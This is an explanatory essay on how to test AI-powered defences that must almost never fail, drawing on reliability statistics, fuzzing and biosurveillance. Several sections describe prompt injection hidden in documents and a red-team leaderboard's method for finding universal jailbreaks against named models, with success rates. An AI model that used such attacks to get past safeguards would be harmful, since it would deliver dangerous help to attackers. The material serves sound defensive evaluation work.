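# Whether AI-powered defences that must be nearly perfect can be adequately tested

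## Defences that must stop almost every attack

Many safeguards are useful even if they often fail, as when a shop catches only half its shoplifters. Others face attacks so damaging, or so easy to repeat once they have worked, that one failure can outweigh a thousand successes. AI now does much of the work in three defences of this kind: automated patching, which repairs security flaws in software; biosurveillance, which watches for dangerous pathogens; and content screening, which stops AI models from giving dangerous help or obeying hostile instructions. People have to test such a defence before relying on it, but ordinary testing is much better at showing that a system usually works than that it almost never fails.

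A *miss* is an attack that the defence fails to stop or detect (statisticians call it a false negative). The *miss rate* is the share of attacks from a stated set or source that the defence misses.

### What goes in, and what a miss costs

OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, runs open-source programs on generated inputs and records the inputs that expose a bug. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google has connected it to CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches. The agent receives the crash details and source code, investigates several possible causes in parallel, chooses one and writes a patch. The system then checks in an isolated environment that the patch compiles, stops the crash and breaks none of the program's functional tests. For now, Google engineers also review each patch by hand. If the system misses a flaw or writes a patch that doesn't fully fix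 it, the flaw remains in every product that uses the code. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that single flaws in open-source code have sometimes caused billions of dollars in damage. It also reports that 17% of US hospitals say ransomware has led to serious patient harm, though unpatched code is only one of the ways ransomware gets into a system.

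SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes a biosurveillance network that, in October 2025, was processing wastewater from twenty US cities. Laboratories read the genetic material in each sample, typically about a billion fragments, without choosing beforehand which virus to look for. Software raises an alert when it finds a known pathogen of concern, and a separate program flags sequences that show signs of engineering. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes AI systems that do related work. Deep-learning models identify known pathogens from genomic data, and a system called HealthMap sifts public reports. HealthMap picked out early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. Missing a pathogen delays the response. When the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed a worldwide network of this sort,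 it pointed out that each day of delay against COVID-19 allowed the virus to grow exponentially.

A content screen checks the input an AI model receives from people or documents, the model's answer, or both. A classifier, usually itself a trained model, decides what may pass. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) considers an assistant that reads documents and uses software tools on a user's behalf. A document can contain both the facts the user wants and instructions that an attacker wrote to redirect the assistant. If the screen misses those instructions, the assistant may take unauthorised actions or disclose private information. Other screens look for requests for dangerous knowledge, and if they miss one, the user gets an answer that nobody can take back.

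### False alarms, coverage and the attacker

A *false alarm* (a false positive) is a harmless event that a defence treats as an attack. All three defences produce them. Kilian and Ingram complain that AI agents that scan code often report flaws that do not exist, and that maintainers waste hours trying to reproduce them. Restrictions that AlphaFold3's developers placed on certain viral sequences initially stopped vaccine researchers from using the model, which predicts protein structures, to design an mpox vaccine. The National Academies report that the delay lasted several weeks.

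In surveillance, it can be hard to tell which alarms are false. SecureBio's program for spotting engineered sequences once correctly flagged a modified virus, but the virus came from vaccine development near a sampling site and posed no threat. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) gives more examples. Anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, is unremarkable because the bacterium probably lives in the local environment, while Nipah virus in Nashville would most likely be a laboratory error. False alarms matter to a defence that must be nearly perfect because the easiest way to miss fewer attacks is to raise the alarm more readily. Since real attacks are rare, most of the extra alarms will be false.

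*Coverage* is the share of possible attacks, or of a stated class of attacks, that a defence stops or a test exercises. Google's automated patches show why the class needs to be stated. They are available for memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program handles its memory) in C or C++ code, and however good they are, they don't protect against a flaw in a program's login rules.

Every figure for misses or coverage also depends on who is attacking. A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts cyber attackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders. An insider with little technical skill can do great damage because he already has access, while a thrill seeker mostly runs tools that other people wrote. Disease surveillance may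 face no attacker at all, since most outbreaks are natural. The hardest case for any defence is the *adaptive attacker*, who studies that defence and tailors the attack to it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The saying that an attacker needs to be lucky only once goes back to the Provisional IRA, the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 its bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party conference. It killed five people, but the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, survived. The IRA claimed the attack later that day in a statement. McIntyre (2024) quotes it in *The Iron Lady and the IRA*: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." In computer security, Lohn lists the attacker's need for only one success among nine arguments that cyber conflict favours offence, and also gives nine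 arguments that it favours defence.

How much luck the defender needs is a matter of simple probability. Suppose the defence misses any one attack with probability *p*. It then stops that attack with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, the chance of stopping all *n* of them is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case the attacker gets through at least once, so

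chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Miss rate | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

A defence that stops 99.9% of attacks, which would be excellent by most standards, has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. To hold the chance of any attack succeeding in *n* attempts to a chosen level *L*, the defence needs a miss rate of *p* = 1 − (1 − *L*)^(1/*n*). For *L* = 1% and *n* = 1,000, that is about 1 in 100,000. When *L* is small, *p* is very nearly *L*/*n*, so ten times as many attempts require a miss rate ten times lower.

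*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) uses a more general version of the formula above, in which the attacker has to get through several defences in a row. The extra defences improve the defender's odds a good deal. With only one defence, the two formulas are the same.

### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that the attacker can make all *n* of them without interference. Real attacks depart from these assumptions in ways that can make the attacker either more or less likely to succeed than calculated.

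Lohn notes that when a worm or a botnet launches many attacks against one target, they typically all fail or all succeed, because they are the same attack. This favours the defender, since a thousand copies amount to one attempt, and at a miss rate of 0.1% the chance of a breach stays at 0.1%. He worries that AI agents could make every attempt different, which would make the 63% chance of a breach realistic.

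The assumption of a constant *p* fails when an attacker learns from each failed attempt, because the next attempt is then more likely to succeed. In Lohn's extreme example, a defence stops the first attempt, but the attacker learns from it how to beat the defence and succeeds on the second, however low the initial miss rate was. A miss rate measured with attacks that were not built for the defence may therefore hold only for the first attempt.

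Attackers can also reuse a successful attack. At a miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tries at random will fail 999 times on average before the first success, but if the same trick keeps working, every later attempt succeeds. In software, an exploit for one flaw works on any machine that runs the same unpatched code. The AI counterpart is a universal *jailbreak*. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal one works across most requests in a field, so a single discovery gives access to most of what the safeguards are meant to block in that field. The formula gives the probability of at least one success, which is a poor guide to the harm once attackers can copy successes.

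Detection reduces an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, and exposure ends the campaign. The attacker then wins about one campaign in eleven, even with no limit on the number of attempts. Lohn's own formula gives about 1 in 23,000, which is far too low because it uses the average number of failures and so ignores attackers who get lucky early. The operator of an AI model can get this benefit by watching for repeated suspicious requests and closing accounts. A software maintainer mostly cannot, because an attacker can search public open-source code for flaws without anybody noticing.

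### How much each defence has to stop

A patching system has to close every flaw that an attacker could exploit. Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates the difficulty with an invented contest between Paddy, who works for the IRA and needs one way into an army computer, and Brian, who has to keep him out. The system has a million bugs, and each takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year and Brian for ten million. In a year, Paddy finds one bug. Brian finds about 10,000 and has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's, though Anderson mistakenly gives these figures as 100,000 and 10%. At that pace, Brian would need about 460 years to be 99% sure of having found any particular bug. AI can multiply the testing hours of both men.

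Anderson thought defenders could make their task easier by removing a whole class of bugs with one repair, as a better compiler might, or by thoroughly searching a critical core if it was small enough. Even then, a flaw is fixed only when the patch is running on the machine. According to IFP, critical security updates to US hospital equipment take an average of 491 days to be applied.

A content screen has to block every answer that would really help an attacker. This is slightly easier than blocking every bad answer, because a vague or wrong reply to a dangerous question does little harm, and some projects need many correct answers in a row. But trying again takes almost no effort, and Majumdar and Chavan observe that blocking one hostile prompt may leave its paraphrases working.

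A single failure matters much less in surveillance, which only has to raise the alarm early enough. A spreading pathogen gives it many chances to do so, and under the repeated-attempts formula those chances now favour the defender. A system with a 30% chance of catching a virus in each weekly sample misses it 70% of the time, but if the samples are independent, the chance of detecting it within eight weeks is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The drawback is delay. If infections double every week, an alarm in week eight comes when there are 128 times as many as in week one. The Nucleic Acid Observatory therefore planned to flag engineered pathogens "early enough to mitigate their worst impacts". *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*, an account by its successor, SecureBio, of its own research, treats sensitivity as the central thing to measure.

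Here too, repeated samples may not be independent, because the method detects only organisms whose genetic material reaches the water. If an organism's material never reaches it, eight weeks of sampling are no more likely to detect that organism than one week.

### What "adequately tested" can mean

People may use any of three standards to judge whether one of these defences has been adequately tested, and much disagreement comes from confusing the standards.

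The strictest claim is that *no misses exist*. One counterexample refutes it, and passing tests proves it only if the tests cover every possible attack. For content screens, Majumdar and Chavan also cite a proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against all possible attacks. They reply that real defences get updates, and they work out what updating can achieve. If there is a finite list of *N* attacks, each open attack has at least a chance *ε* of being discovered in each round of testing, every discovery leads to a working repair, and no later change undoes a repair, then the chance that any attack remains open after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ. With a million attacks and *ε* = 0.1%, about 18,400 rounds bring that chance below 1%. If the list keeps growing, as it does when models accept longer inputs, some attack may always be open even if each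 one is eventually repaired. The conditions are also demanding, because it is hard to show that testers have a real chance of finding an attack that no one has thought of.

A more modest standard is that the miss rate is below a stated bound, with stated confidence, against a stated attacker. For example, the miss rate might have to be below 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence, against criminals who can query the system but have not seen its code. A test can in principle support such a claim, but all three parts are needed. A miss rate without a confidence level may rest on a handful of trials, and if the attacker is not specified, the rate does not show how well the defence works against one who adapts.

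The third standard is that *the evidence is good enough to decide on use*, which depends on the alternatives and the stakes as well as the miss rate. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43. Tools that leave 20 of 63 flaws open cannot guarantee that software is safe, but the result is still a fairly persuasive reason to give them to volunteers who maintain code in their spare time, because the flaws would otherwise remain until someone found them by hand.

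In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor would judge most defences by this last standard. Gaynor disputes the saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once, arguing that defenders win when breaking in costs attackers more than they gain, even if it remains possible. This is sound advice against a thief, but it is less useful against a virus, which has no budget to exhaust, or an attacker who wants destruction more than profit.

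## What a run of tests without a failure shows

A content screen that blocks 1,000 test attacks out of 1,000 has a measured miss rate of zero, but its true miss rate may well be higher. A screen that misses one attack in 2,000 would still block all of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks about 61% of the time, and one that misses one in 500 would do so about 14% of the time. A clean run still limits how high the miss rate is likely to be, because a higher rate makes a clean run less likely.

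### The rule of three

As with repeated attacks, if each test attack gets through with probability *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

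95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A defence that must be nearly perfect needs many more tests. To keep the total risk from 1,000 attempts at 1%, its failure rate must be about 1 in 100,000, and confirming that rate takes almost 300,000 tests without a failure. At the same 1% risk, testers need about 300 such tests for every attack that the defence will face.

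A single miss during the run raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If testers repair the flaw, they have to start counting again before they can use the rule on the repaired defence, because it is a new system and the repair may have broken something.

The 95% is a property of the method. If the true miss rate were above the bound, a run of this length without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. This alone does not establish a 95% chance that this particular defence's miss rate is below the bound, because that would also require a view, formed before the tests, of how likely different miss rates were.

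### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, when some aircraft equipment had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, a single copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

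Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered possible shortcuts in testing. One is to test faster than the system runs in use. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to about sixteen months. This does not help with flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It could help in biosurveillance, where software that receives a batch of samples each week could be tested quickly on decades of simulated batches, if the simulations are realistic.

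Another shortcut is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs. But at ten tests a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

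Redundancy could reduce the testing needed, but how much depends on whether different versions of a program fail independently. In this method, three teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. That figure can be calculated from much shorter tests of each version. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Butler and Finelli add that running versions together without a joint failure shows little, because if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

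### What prior knowledge can add

Before developers test a defence, they know how they built it and how similar systems have fared. Bayesian statistics lets them state this knowledge as probabilities and update them with the test results. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses this approach to examine how much such knowledge helps.

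If every miss rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before testing, then after *n* tests without a miss there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, close to the result from the rule of three. There is only about an even chance that the next *n* tests will also be free of misses.

Prior knowledge can improve on this, though sometimes only because the tester has assumed most of the conclusion. Suppose engineers think a defence is either perfect or misses one attack in 10,000, and that the two are equally likely. A thousand clean tests raise the probability that it is perfect from 50% to 52.5%, and 30,000 raise it to 95%. If the alternative to perfection is a miss rate of one in a million, 30,000 clean tests raise the probability to only 51%. Confidence in an extremely low miss rate then has to come almost entirely from what the engineers believed before testing.

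Littlewood and Strigini consider a product whose makers used a method that had worked well on similar products, and which then ran for a long time without failing. They conclude that these two facts together justify more trust than either alone, but not very much more. They also consider building trust through a series of small improvements, as engineers do with physical machines, but in some large programs reliability levels off after many repairs because each new repair is as likely to do harm as good. They trace the difficulty of building trust to a "paucity of evidence" that better statistics cannot fix.

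One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that barred safety engineers from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Confirming that figure takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the rest of the plant's safety has to come from elsewhere.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, also reject the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather. A proposed British reactor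 needed a protection system that failed at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B plant twenty years earlier. By the rule of three, showing that the system met this requirement would take three billion tests without a failure.

Fast computers have made very long test runs easier to carry out, and AI-written tests have presumably made them easier still. Littlewood and Strigini warn that other doubts then matter more, particularly about the *test oracle*, whatever decides whether a test was passed. If the oracle overlooks half of all misses, *n* clean tests give a bound of 6/*n* on the miss rate. No number of tests will reveal a kind of miss that the oracle always overlooks.

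### The inputs that an attacker chooses

The rule of three also assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the system will meet in use. Engineers call the distribution of those inputs the *operational profile*. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build it into their measure of reliability for image classifiers and similar systems, which is the probability that the system misclassifies an input drawn at random from the profile. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x*, and *f*(*x*) is 1 when the system fails on *x* and 0 when it does not, then

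failure rate = sum of *q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) over all possible inputs

A system can have a low failure rate because it handles most inputs well, or because the inputs it handles badly rarely occur. Even without an attacker, it is hard to know how often each input will occur. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully describe the inputs a self-driving car will meet, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road.

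An attacker changes *q* on purpose. A screen might wrongly pass one input in ten billion under its ordinary profile. Users whose inputs follow that profile would almost never see it fail, but an attacker who has found a faulty input can send only that input, which makes the failure rate 100%. If *f*(*x*) equals 1 for even one input, some choice of *q* brings the failure rate to 1, so only the strictest standard, that no misses exist, is enough against an attacker who can choose any input.

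Testers can still estimate the risk from an attacker who has to search for a working attack. His attempts also follow a distribution, set by the methods he knows and the order in which he tries them. If testers draw their attacks from the same distribution, the rule of three gives a valid upper bound on his chance of success per attempt. The bound applies only to attackers who search in that way, so testers have to report exactly how they searched.

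### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, did this on a large scale. Their *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, reports tests of the safeguards on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. All four companies have since released or announced newer models, so the results describe the safeguards as they were that summer.

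The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and set rules that restrict how they can be combined but still allow more than 100 million variants. A program composed 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced *red-teamer*, a person who attacks a defence to test it, composed another 500 from blocks that tend to work. The team ran all 1,500 against each model.

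To count as a universal jailbreak, a variant had to get real help with at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each field had 72 requests. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each variant on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on another 24. Only variants that passed both rounds were tested on all 72.

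| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | In 500 expert variants | Average spend per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | no finds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | no finds |

The two middle columns show how much the success rate depends on the source of the attacks. Random search and the expert faced the same safeguards and used the same building blocks, but random search succeeded 6.3% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's search succeeded 77% and 46% of the time. The two methods did well in the same fields, so the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already touched. A defender who had measured only the random rate would have underestimated this expert's success rate by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini.

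A defence can also let some attacks through even when testers find no universal jailbreak. A variant that obtained half of the dangerous answers in a field would not have counted as universal. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the harmful cyber requests without any jailbreak at least once in ten tries. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often a single attack gets through, reported a 1.4% success rate for chemical misuse against OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If attempts were independent, fifty of them at that rate would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

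### How no finds became a price

The leaderboard ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues divided what they had spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search found none for the other two models, so the team instead estimated the cost by modelling an attacker who needs just one universal jailbreak.

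This imagined attacker takes variants in random order. He tries each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on about a hundred. He stops at the first one that proves universal. Leaving out some refinements, his expected cost is

price per attempt × attempts per variant × (variants in the pool ÷ expected number of confirmed finds)

A further factor raises the cost when the successful variants are near-copies of one another. If no variant works, the expected number of finds is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. To avoid that, the team replaced the number of finds with −ln 0.05, or about 3, the same 3 as in the rule of three. In effect, they assumed the highest success rate that the clean run had not ruled out. For 1,000 random variants, that rate is one find per 334 variants on average. Multiplying this by the cost of testing each variant gave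 a cost of more than $14,200.

Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker will have to spend at least that much if a universal jailbreak exists. This overstates the result, because the formula gives an average. If 0.3% of variants work, an attacker has about a 26% chance of finding a working one among the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost. The figure is also based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random.

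Outsiders also cannot check the calculation, because the team did not publish the price per attempt. The same $14,200 appears wherever nothing was found, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, even though the models presumably differ in price. It is also the figure for a less careful attacker who skips the quick trial on eight requests. It looks more like one ceiling applied everywhere than a separate estimate for each model.

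*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compares an average spend of $58 with a modelled cost of more than $14,000 when it stresses the gap between models. The modelled cost for the careful attacker is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. When modelled costs are used for both sides, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is still at least 69-fold in cyber and 139-fold in chemistry.

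### What 1,000 random draws leave open

If 1,000 random draws turn up no universal jailbreak, the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to about 0.3%. In a pool of 100 million variants, that would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test cannot rule out that many, though it is not evidence that they exist, and there may be none. If there were 300,000, an attacker who repeated the search with 1,000 fresh draws would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

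The figure is approximate because the team spread the sample across 23 basic strategies, with about 43 variants of each, instead of drawing evenly from the whole pool. The 0.3% bound holds if every strategy accounts for a similar share of the pool, but it is much weaker if one strategy accounts for most of it, because a strategy that failed in all 43 tests could still have a success rate of nearly 7%.

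Testing more variants would lower the bound, but only slowly. To be 95% sure of catching a single working variant among 100 million, testers would have to try 95 million of them. FAR.AI's random search cost about $3.65 per variant on Grok 4.5, including the follow-up tests. At that price, testing 95 million variants would cost about $350 million for one model, and it would not cover attacks outside the pool.

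The tests left out some of the strongest attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded every method that adjusts the attack to the model's responses, because running such methods across so many requests would have been too expensive. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the team did not set out to run the hardest possible test. The clean result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore covers only attackers who do not adapt to the model's responses.

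### The grader's own misses

People could not read several hundred thousand answers, so an AI grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each one in three ways. To check the grader, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked those where they and the grader disagreed. The grader had missed 58 of the 246 true successes (23.6%) and counted 2.3% of the true failures as successes.

The grader missed 23.6% of true successes, but it could have missed a larger share of universal jailbreaks, because a variant had to show at least 54 successes out of 72 to count as one. If the misses were spread evenly, a variant that worked on all 72 requests would show only about 55 successes, and one that worked on 90% of them would usually fall short. The misses were probably less even than that, because the team confirmed ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 even though the grader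 missed a third of true successes in biology. But the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

The choice of sample may also make the grader look better than it was. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sample was chosen to include roughly equal numbers of answers that the grader had marked as successes and as failures. People judged 58 of the 206 marked failures (28%) to be successes. Marked failures are probably much more common than marked successes in a random search, so the grader would miss more than 23.6% of the true successes there.

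The grader's miss rate is unknown for the models where no successes were found, because it can only be measured on a sample that contains successes. The sample included 100 random answers each from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the second look the labellers counted none of them as a true success. That is reassuring, but by the rule of three, up to 3% of each model's answers could still have been successes. If the grader overlooked half of the universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5, the bound of 300,000 working variants would double to 600,000.

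### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues use the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date protection, so that no known or easily discovered attack from this family reliably gets help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. They chose attacks that other companies' published defences already stop, so a model that fails is behind the state of the art. A model may still be insecure even if it passes.

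This is a sensible use of the test, which is much better for comparing models than for certifying them. If random variants had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol as often as they did against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the time, the chance of all 1,000 failing would have been about one in 77 million. A company choosing between the two models could reasonably rely on that difference, at least against attackers who search in this way. To show that the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was below one in a million, FAR.AI would have needed about three million random variants to fail, instead of 1,000.

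## Estimating the failures that testing has not found

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and the fact that none of them failed. A long test run also shows which behaviours a system produced and how often, and the rare ones give a clue to what remains unseen. Ecologists have used such clues for decades. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect to find on a return trip. Software testers likewise ask how many new bugs further testing will find. They also ask how many there are to find, which *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) treats as a separate question.

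### Species in a program

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes, as OSS-Fuzz does. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a fuzzing run as an ecological survey. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and its species is whatever the tester chooses to record, such as the path the input takes through the code and whether it crashes the program.

Many engineers doubted that anyone could reason from tested inputs to untested ones. The computer scientist John Rushby argued that a few measurements can establish a bridge's strength because bridges behave continuously, whereas software can handle one input perfectly and fail on a nearly identical one. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme replies that newer statistical methods do not need continuity, because they use only the number of times each kind of behaviour has appeared.

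The central formula comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good wanted to know how likely the next German naval message was to use a three-letter key that they had not seen before. Their answer, the Good–Turing estimate, is

chance that the next observation is new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose testers make 1,000 random attempts against a content screen and find twelve distinct ways past it. Seven turn up repeatedly and five only once. The chance that the next attempt reveals a thirteenth is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The rule of three could not have given this figure because it applies only when testing finds no failures.

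To see why the formula works, take one of the 1,000 attempts out at random. It differs in kind from all the other 999 only if it is one of the five, and the chance of that is 5/1,000. A fresh attempt is in almost the same position as the one taken out. More exactly, if each kind turns up with its own fixed probability *p*, then after *n* observations

average Good–Turing estimate = sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds

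average chance that the next is new = sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all kinds

The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks it on simulated messages. In the first 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

Böhme's main example is a week-long run of a popular fuzzer, AFL, on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images.

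| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The fuzzer found no crash. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one can be no higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. Böhme offers this second chance as an upper bound on the remaining risk. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a bound about thirty times lower after 24 hours. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for showing whether further fuzzing is likely to find anything new, and it still works after testers have found failures.

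A related formula estimates how many species remain:

number unseen ≈ (number seen once)² ÷ (2 × number seen twice)

For libjpeg-turbo, this gives an estimate of about 1,430 unseen paths after 12 hours and 107 after 24. Neither estimate matched the number of new paths the fuzzer went on to find by the end of the week, which was about 450 after the 12-hour mark and about 300 after the 24-hour mark.

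### Fuzzers that learn

One reason for such errors is that AFL is a *greybox* fuzzer, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose new inputs. It keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make more. Suppose a bug lies behind a check that random inputs pass once in a million times, and that one in a thousand of the inputs that pass triggers the bug. A *blackbox* fuzzer, which ignores earlier results, triggers the bug about once in a billion inputs. Once AFL finds an input that passes the check, it makes altered copies of that input. If most of them also pass, the chance of triggering the bug rises towards one in a thousand.

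The Good–Turing estimate assumes that these chances stay fixed. When they rise during the run, the estimate is too low, an error known as *adaptive bias*. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 shortly before the sixth hour, then suddenly climbed. An engineer who stopped the run at that plateau would have missed almost half the paths.

Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, using 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and judged that the bias faded as runs grew longer, because a fuzzer adapts less when it rarely finds anything new. Three years later, however, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk of a greybox run. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk falls below the permitted level, the actual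 risk might not fall that far without a run orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposed two new classes of estimator that allow for the bias.

Some tools analyse a program's code and aim every test at a path that no earlier test has taken. Böhme excludes these tools from the framework because they never draw the same species twice. An AI agent that reads the code before choosing each test presumably falls outside the framework too.

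### Whether the estimates can be trusted

Good–Turing can also give far too high an estimate, because one input usually runs many pieces of code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which the hundredth test is the first to enter a long, rarely used branch. The number of code pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 tests gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. The paper instead counts the tests that run at least one such piece. Only three of the hundred do, so the estimate becomes 3%. On eight real programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. An estimate that is too high mostly wastes computing time, while one that is too low can lead people to rely on an unsafe defence.

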